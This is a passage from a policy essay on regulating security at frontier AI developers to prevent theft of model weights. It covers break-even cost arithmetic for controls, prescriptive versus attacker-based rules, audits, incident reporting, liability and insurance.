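Regulators don't need proof that a control works before requiring it. They need reason to expect that it will prevent more harm than it costs. Suppose that a developer has a 5% yearly chance of losing its weights, that a theft would cause $10 billion in harm, and that a control costs $100 million a year. The expected loss is 0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million a year. The control is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of theft by more than a fifth:

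break-even cut = yearly cost of the control ÷ (yearly chance of theft × loss)

= $100 million ÷ $500 million = 20%

All three inputs are invented, and the answer changes a lot with each of them:

| Change to the example | Break-even cut in the chance of theft |
|---|---|
| No change | 20% |
| 10% yearly chance of theft | 10% |
| 1% yearly chance of theft | 100% |
| $100 billion loss | 2% |
| $1 billion loss | The control can't pay for itself |
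| Control costs $10 million a year | 2% |
| Control also slows research, at a cost of $200 million a year | 60% |

The chance of theft is especially uncertain. No thefts are known, which is consistent with a yearly rate from zero to about 10% per developer, or higher if some thefts stay secret. The size of the loss is also disputed. It would be lower if a rival could get most of a model's abilities by training on its answers, and much higher if the stolen copy helped someone build a weapon.

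The research delay a control causes can cost more than the control itself. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on research and a control wastes 1% of that, the delay costs $200 million, twice the price of the control. If it wastes 2%, the total cost is $500 million a year, and the control would break even only if it prevented every theft. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply chains and restricting employees' access. Mehta reports that these measures could slow the development of models. MFA on every account has no comparable cost, so requiring it takes much weaker evidence than requiring developers to move all research onto an isolated network.

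A developer has a reason to exaggerate how much a security control would delay its work, and people who want frontier AI to advance more slowly would count some of that delay as a benefit. A regulator could ask for a trial of the control on one research team before requiring it across the company.

The calculation also shows that a control can be worth requiring even when the evidence for it is inconclusive. Suppose experts think a control is equally likely to halve the chance of theft and to do nothing. The average cut is 25%, which is above the 20% break-even point, so the control is worth requiring. If it works, waiting five years for better evidence would lose $750 million, because the control would prevent $250 million in expected harm each year at a cost of $100 million. If it doesn't work, waiting would save $500 million. On average, requiring the control now is better by $125 million.

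The margin is narrow, since waiting would be better if the chance that the control works were below 40% instead of 50%. But five years of data from about ten developers would barely help to settle whether the control works, so the regulator would probably face the same choice again. Hiring a team to attack the control would take months and could at least rule out that it does nothing.

The main objection to this reasoning is that it can justify almost anything. With a loss of $100 billion, a $100 million control needs to cut the chance of theft by only 2%, and no study or panel of experts can distinguish 2% from zero. The objection is strong against judging each control on its own. Controls overlap, and each one that works leaves less risk for the next to remove. In the original example, suppose that every control costs $100 million and cuts the remaining chance of theft by 40%:

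| Control added | Chance of theft beforehand | Break-even cut | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 20% | Yes |
| Second | 3% | 33% | Yes |
| Third | 1.8% | 56% | No |

Regulators would do better to start with the measures that remove the most risk per dollar and recalculate after each one, because assessing each control against the full 5% would lead them to require all three. Closing gaps in cheap controls usually comes first. If extending MFA to a developer's last few accounts costs $1 million a year, it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of theft by at least 0.2%. Russian hackers got into Microsoft through a single test account without MFA.

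### Naming controls or naming attackers

Some proposals would have the government name the controls. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, says the AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta). A rule such as "MFA on every account" is easy for a company to understand and for an inspector to check. It also avoids the problem with SB 53, under which a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

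Woods and Seymour's review found no evidence to support requiring ordinary firms to adopt particular controls, mainly because a firm can install a control badly and still comply. A rule for AI developers could reduce this problem by specifying what each control must cover and requiring tests. Inspecting ten developers closely is also far more practical than inspecting thousands of firms.

Named controls can also go out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let an agency set standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. The advocacy group criticises SB 53 for giving no agency the power to update its text, even though the law recognises that the text may become outdated. The experts behind the EU code recommended reviewing it regularly, such as every two years,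 with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time when a criminal group can start attacking a new kind of device within months, as Akira did with SonicWall. The delay matters less for measures such as a register of all copies of the weights, which will probably stay useful even if attackers change their methods.

The alternative is to name the attacker a company must be able to stop and let the company choose how. This suits AI developers because their systems differ, and a strict limit on outbound data that works for a research cluster would not work for a popular chatbot. The EU code combines the two approaches. It sets a goal based on attackers and lists controls that a company can replace with equivalents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code's safety and security chapter could shape what other governments expect of frontier developers.

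A goal is useful only if somebody can tell whether the company has met it. Nobody can prove that a network would withstand a foreign intelligence service, and a company that writes its own goal may choose an easy one. The code limits how easy the goal can be by setting a minimum attacker that it must cover. The dated commitments in the White House accord include no such minimum.

Companies' existing frameworks are a poor basis for an audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Many commitments used phrases such as "as appropriate", which made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.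 According to the paper, it is also still legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53.

These scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their security, and some frameworks have changed since. The criteria are demanding and follow a risk management framework that one of the paper's researchers helped write. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the vagueness. An auditor could test a promise that no more than 50 people can read the weights, but could do little with a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

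An audit's value also depends on the auditor's access and independence. Anthropic objected to a recent assessment of its security, saying the assessors had not seen its internal systems. An auditor with full access could answer that objection, but an auditor that the developer pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. The EU code requires outside reviewers to be financially independent of the developer. A government could go further by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer for the work.

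A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Those fines would give a company a much stronger reason to comply than SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. But the programme would show how well a developer protects its model's weights only if it tested the company's security as well as the model's dangerous abilities.

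### Requiring reports first

Another view is that governments should collect evidence before they impose expensive controls. Much of the evidence from ordinary firms exists, but insurers and lawyers keep it private. Requiring reports costs far less than rebuilding a data centre, and governments can use the reports to write better rules later.

For AI developers, reports of thefts alone would not be enough, because there may be none for years. Less serious intrusions would be more informative. Suppose that each developer has two intrusions a year that reach its internal systems, and that a control halves this to one. The developer-years needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference are roughly:

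7.84 × (2 + 1) ÷ (2 − 1)² ≈ 24

Ten developers split into two groups of five would provide this in about five years. Detecting a drop in thefts from 10% to 5% a year would take about 86 years. The shorter estimate assumes that intrusions are independent and that only half the developers adopt the control, neither of which is likely. Preventing more intrusions also might not prevent more thefts, just as most compromised accounts at ordinary firms never lead to an insurance claim. A record of how each intruder got in and what stopped them would still be useful without any statistics.

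Regulators would collect little of this information under current law. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the 2023 intrusion into its internal forum as a weight theft, because nobody was injured and no weights were taken. Under the EU code, companies that report a serious incident are to include patterns in near misses, but only in later reports, and a company without a serious incident has nothing to file. California and New York will publish only anonymised summaries of the incidents they review, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. There are so few developers that removing names may not hide which company a report concerns, so the states may also leave out the technical details that other developers most need.

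A government can start requiring reports and basic controls at the same time. It has no good reason to delay MFA on every account or a register of the weights while it gathers data. The strongest objection to waiting for reports is that they can't undo a theft that happens in the meantime, though this matters little for a control with a doubtful benefit and a high cost.

Rosen also wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help (Mehta). This would address a problem that no rule for companies can fix, which is that a developer can't find out alone which foreign services are targeting it.

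### Liability and insurance

A government could also make developers pay for the harm that follows a theft and let them choose the controls. This would correct for developers bearing only some of the harm. A developer liable for the full $10 billion in the original example would find the $100 million control worth buying if it cut the chance of theft by more than 20%. Liability would also encourage developers to use knowledge of their own systems that a regulator may lack.

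However, people harmed by an attack that used a stolen model would struggle to win in court. A hospital, for example, would have to show that the attacker used the stolen copy rather than one of the many models anyone can download, and that better security would have prevented the theft. Even if the developer lost, it might not be able to pay $10 billion. The RAISE Act does not help victims, because it creates no right for private parties to sue over violations and leaves developers free to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

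Insurance could cover the financial loss, but an insurer would struggle to price it. At a 5% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, the premium before expenses would be $500 million. Since the record is consistent with any rate from zero to about 10%, the fair premium could be anywhere from zero to $1 billion. An insurer also couldn't spread the risk widely. If it covered ten such developers and their risks were independent, it would collect $5 billion a year and have about a 40% chance of at least one $10 billion claim. Because developers share suppliers and attackers, several claims could also come at once.

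Liability might even reduce what everyone learns from an attack. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in their interviews that fear of lawsuits already leads lawyers for ordinary firms to tell investigators not to write final reports. With $10 billion at stake, an AI developer's lawyers would probably be even more cautious. A law that made developers liable would therefore work better if it also required them to disclose how the attacker got in.

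Insurers helped spread MFA and EDR among ordinary firms by making them conditions of cover, even though they had little data at the time. They could likewise make cover for AI developers conditional on regular attack tests or a complete register of the weights. But insurers are concerned with the losses they would have to pay for. Unless the law makes developers liable for harm to outsiders, insurers have little reason to demand controls that mainly protect those outsiders.
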